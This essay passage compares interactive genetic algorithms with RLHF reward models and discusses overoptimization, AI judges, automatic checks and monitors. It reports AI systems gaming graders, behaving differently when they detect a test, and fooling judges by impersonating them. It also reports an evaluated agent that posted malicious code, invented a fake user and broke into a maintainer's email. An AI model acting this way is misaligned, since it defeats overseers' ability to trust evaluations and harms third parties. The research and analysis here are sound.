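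Additional data has limits of its own. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes that the greatest achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. A team that has few labels but lets the system stray far from the original model gets no benefit from the extra distance and risks overoptimization. When labels are the limit, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, or 500 times as many, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. Experiments with reward models of three sizes fitted this pattern closely, but a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in most of them. The labels again came from a large reward model, so the law still needs a test with human raters.

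Pretraining may also give reward models preferences that no rater expressed. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, suggest that when a system's outputs become unusual, reward models may revert to preferences inherited from the language models they started from. They did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, two reward models built on the same language model could agree about an unusual answer for reasons unrelated to the labels. GP-Music's network had learned very little, but everything it had learned about good tunes came from its rater.

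Modern reward models are larger and trained on more data, so they predict preferences between ordinary candidates far better than any 1990s network could. This difference weakens the comparison between the two settings for ordinary candidates. It matters less for the strange candidates that a long search produces, since Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in much larger models.

### Personal taste and judging for others

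A woman who breeds vase designs for her own shelf can hardly be wrong about which one she likes. An annotator, however, chooses answers for strangers, often on subjects she doesn't know well, and may be unable to check them. In Wen and colleagues' study, for example, evaluators approved more wrong answers after training had made the answers more convincing.

Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between the reward model and the labels from the gap between the labels and what people really want. Their experiment measured only the first, because the gold model was right by definition. They cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object as an example of the second. In an IGA that serves personal taste, the second gap almost disappears, so IGA researchers had little occasion to study it.

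But whether raters judge for themselves or for others doesn't fully separate the two settings. The women in Wang and Takagi's image search looked for "energetic" pictures that other women then judged. Başkent's listeners worked on a method intended for patients, and designers usually sell their vases. Meanwhile, people who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT or vote on the Arena judge answers to their own questions by their own standards, and users like these still approved flattering answers.

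So how much of the result people can see when they judge it seems to matter more than whom they are judging for. Raters can see the whole of a picture on the screen, but neither a user nor an annotator can yet see the effects of advice when they rate it. Hiring the model's own users as raters would therefore not remove this difference between the fields.

### Candidates that can represent their raters

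If visitors like faces, evolved pictures of faces spread, but the formula that draws a face does not refer to the visitors. A score can go wrong without the system representing a rater, and even without a human rater. OpenAI's 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses the boat to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. The boat was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, since it had no concept of a reward. A language model may be reward-seeking even when it writes a program properly, if it noticed that it could fake its way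 past the tests and decided against it because a grader would probably catch this. A rater who sees only the program can't tell this model from one that never considered cheating.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiment, said in one of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

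A model's awareness of testing undermines a check that both fields rely on, human ratings of outputs in a test. Playing old and new DarwinTunes loops to volunteers was a valid check because a loop sounds the same in an experiment as on the website. The same would be true of tunes saved from GP-Music at different stages. But a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use, so even careful blind ratings of its answers may reflect only its behavior under test. Gao and colleagues expected a problem like this. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could.

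In another lecture, Christiano described a model that treated people as part of the problem it had to solve. According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), an Anthropic Claude agent in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to complete a challenge. When the code's maintainers obstructed it, the agent invented a second user to support its request and broke into a maintainer's email. A picture in an interactive genetic algorithm could not take such actions. The incident shows that a model can represent and deceive people, but the maintainers were not its raters, so it does not show that human preference labels taught the model to do this.

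A model that can represent its raters could also use this ability to serve them better. If an annotator prefers a long answer because it explains more, a capable model may learn that reason, whereas GP-Music's network could only have learned the preference for length. Training isn't guaranteed to favor this use over flattery, since both can raise the reward, and when they do, the reward alone can't distinguish them.

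### Human labels, AI judges and automatic checks

Lambert describes how reward now also comes from AI judges and automatic checks. People outside the companies cannot easily establish how much each source contributes to the most capable models, but the move away from reliance on human raters alone is clear enough. This makes experience with tired and inconsistent raters less directly relevant than it was for InstructGPT.

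Using AI judges removes fatigue, deadlines and boredom, but their judgements can still be inconsistent. An AI judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change its choice when the answers swap places. AI judges also inherit a preference for longer answers and may pick up other preferences from the human judgements they learned from.

Raychev and colleagues tested AI judges as a source of reward for creative writing. They trained a large reference judge on votes on stories from Reddit, used its choices to train smaller judges, and used the smaller judges' choices to train the writing models. Some of the smaller judges answered at once, and others reasoned first. The judges that reasoned agreed with the reference judge more often on prepared pairs of stories. Yet in seven of eight settings, the writing model trained by the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak, as measured by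 the reference judge. In five of the eight, the difference was larger than chance in the comparisons would explain.

The two kinds of judge also differed in how the researchers had trained them, so reasoning may not be the cause. A separate test varied only how long a judge had trained. The writer trained against a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy was better than the one trained against a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. A judge can therefore be more accurate on ordinary examples and still be a worse target for training. This matters for GP-Music, where the researchers relied on the network's average error on test ratings.

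In one of the settings, 94% of the best-rated writer's stories opened with the same line. GenJam's solos had the same problem, because scoring candidates one or two at a time doesn't penalize repetition. The best-rated stories may not have been better, either. When Raychev and colleagues had a different AI judge compare the two kinds of writer in two settings, it preferred the one trained by the quick judge in 42 of 80 cases, which could easily be chance.

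Automatic checks go further by removing both personal taste and inconsistency, because a program compares each answer with the correct one. They also change the effect of a larger search. Yano and colleagues note that if each attempt has a probability $p$ of being correct, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is about $1 - e^{-np}$. With $p$ = 5%, a hundred attempts succeed more than 99% of the time. A perfect checker will pick out a correct answer if there is one, so additional attempts can only raise the chance of success.

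Real checks are often imperfect, and a model can exploit their flaws without persuading anyone. A program can pass the tests without doing its job, like the ones that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing two simple tests. Checks also cover only some of what people want from AI. A story, advice about a quarrel, or a handsome vase has no answer key, so people or models that learned from people still have to judge it.

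Developers can add a monitor that looks for cheating during training and lowers the reward when it finds some. This can backfire, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, because monitors make mistakes and the penalty favors whatever cheating they miss. A monitor that works early in training may therefore miss the cheating that remains later. Models trained against AI judges have learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, or to fool the judge by impersonating it.

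### The warning about gamed grading

In his lectures, Christiano went well beyond the reliability of ratings and spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. Part of the reason is RLHF, which he helped to invent. In Field's paraphrase, he and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosts the lectures, called RLHF a temporary fix because training rewards a high score rather than real help, and AI systems are learning to game the grading.

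Good evidence supports the last part. Hu and colleagues point out that documents published with recent leading models report reward hacking, and that the hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved. Much of this hacking happens on tasks with automatic checks or AI judges, so replacing human raters has not ended the problem.

Other results are more encouraging. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, weakening the penalty for straying from the original model improved the writing. As they reduced the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 0.002, the writer's peak rating from the reference judge rose from 357 to 1,122 on a scale like that of chess ratings. The reference judge may share the smaller judges' preferences, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if more optimization pressure simply made the writing worse. Better reward models, fresh labels and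 pessimistic selection have also each reduced overoptimization in experiments.

Hu and colleagues found a way to use a monitor without penalizing the model for the cheating it detects. When the monitor detects cheating in an attempt, the program confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In the experiments, this prevented even kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned the task.

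These remedies worked in small models with simple monitors or simulated raters, but Christiano's warning is about models that can reason about whoever grades them. An experiment on a small writing model can't show that a remedy will work on those more capable models. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes an interview in which Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.
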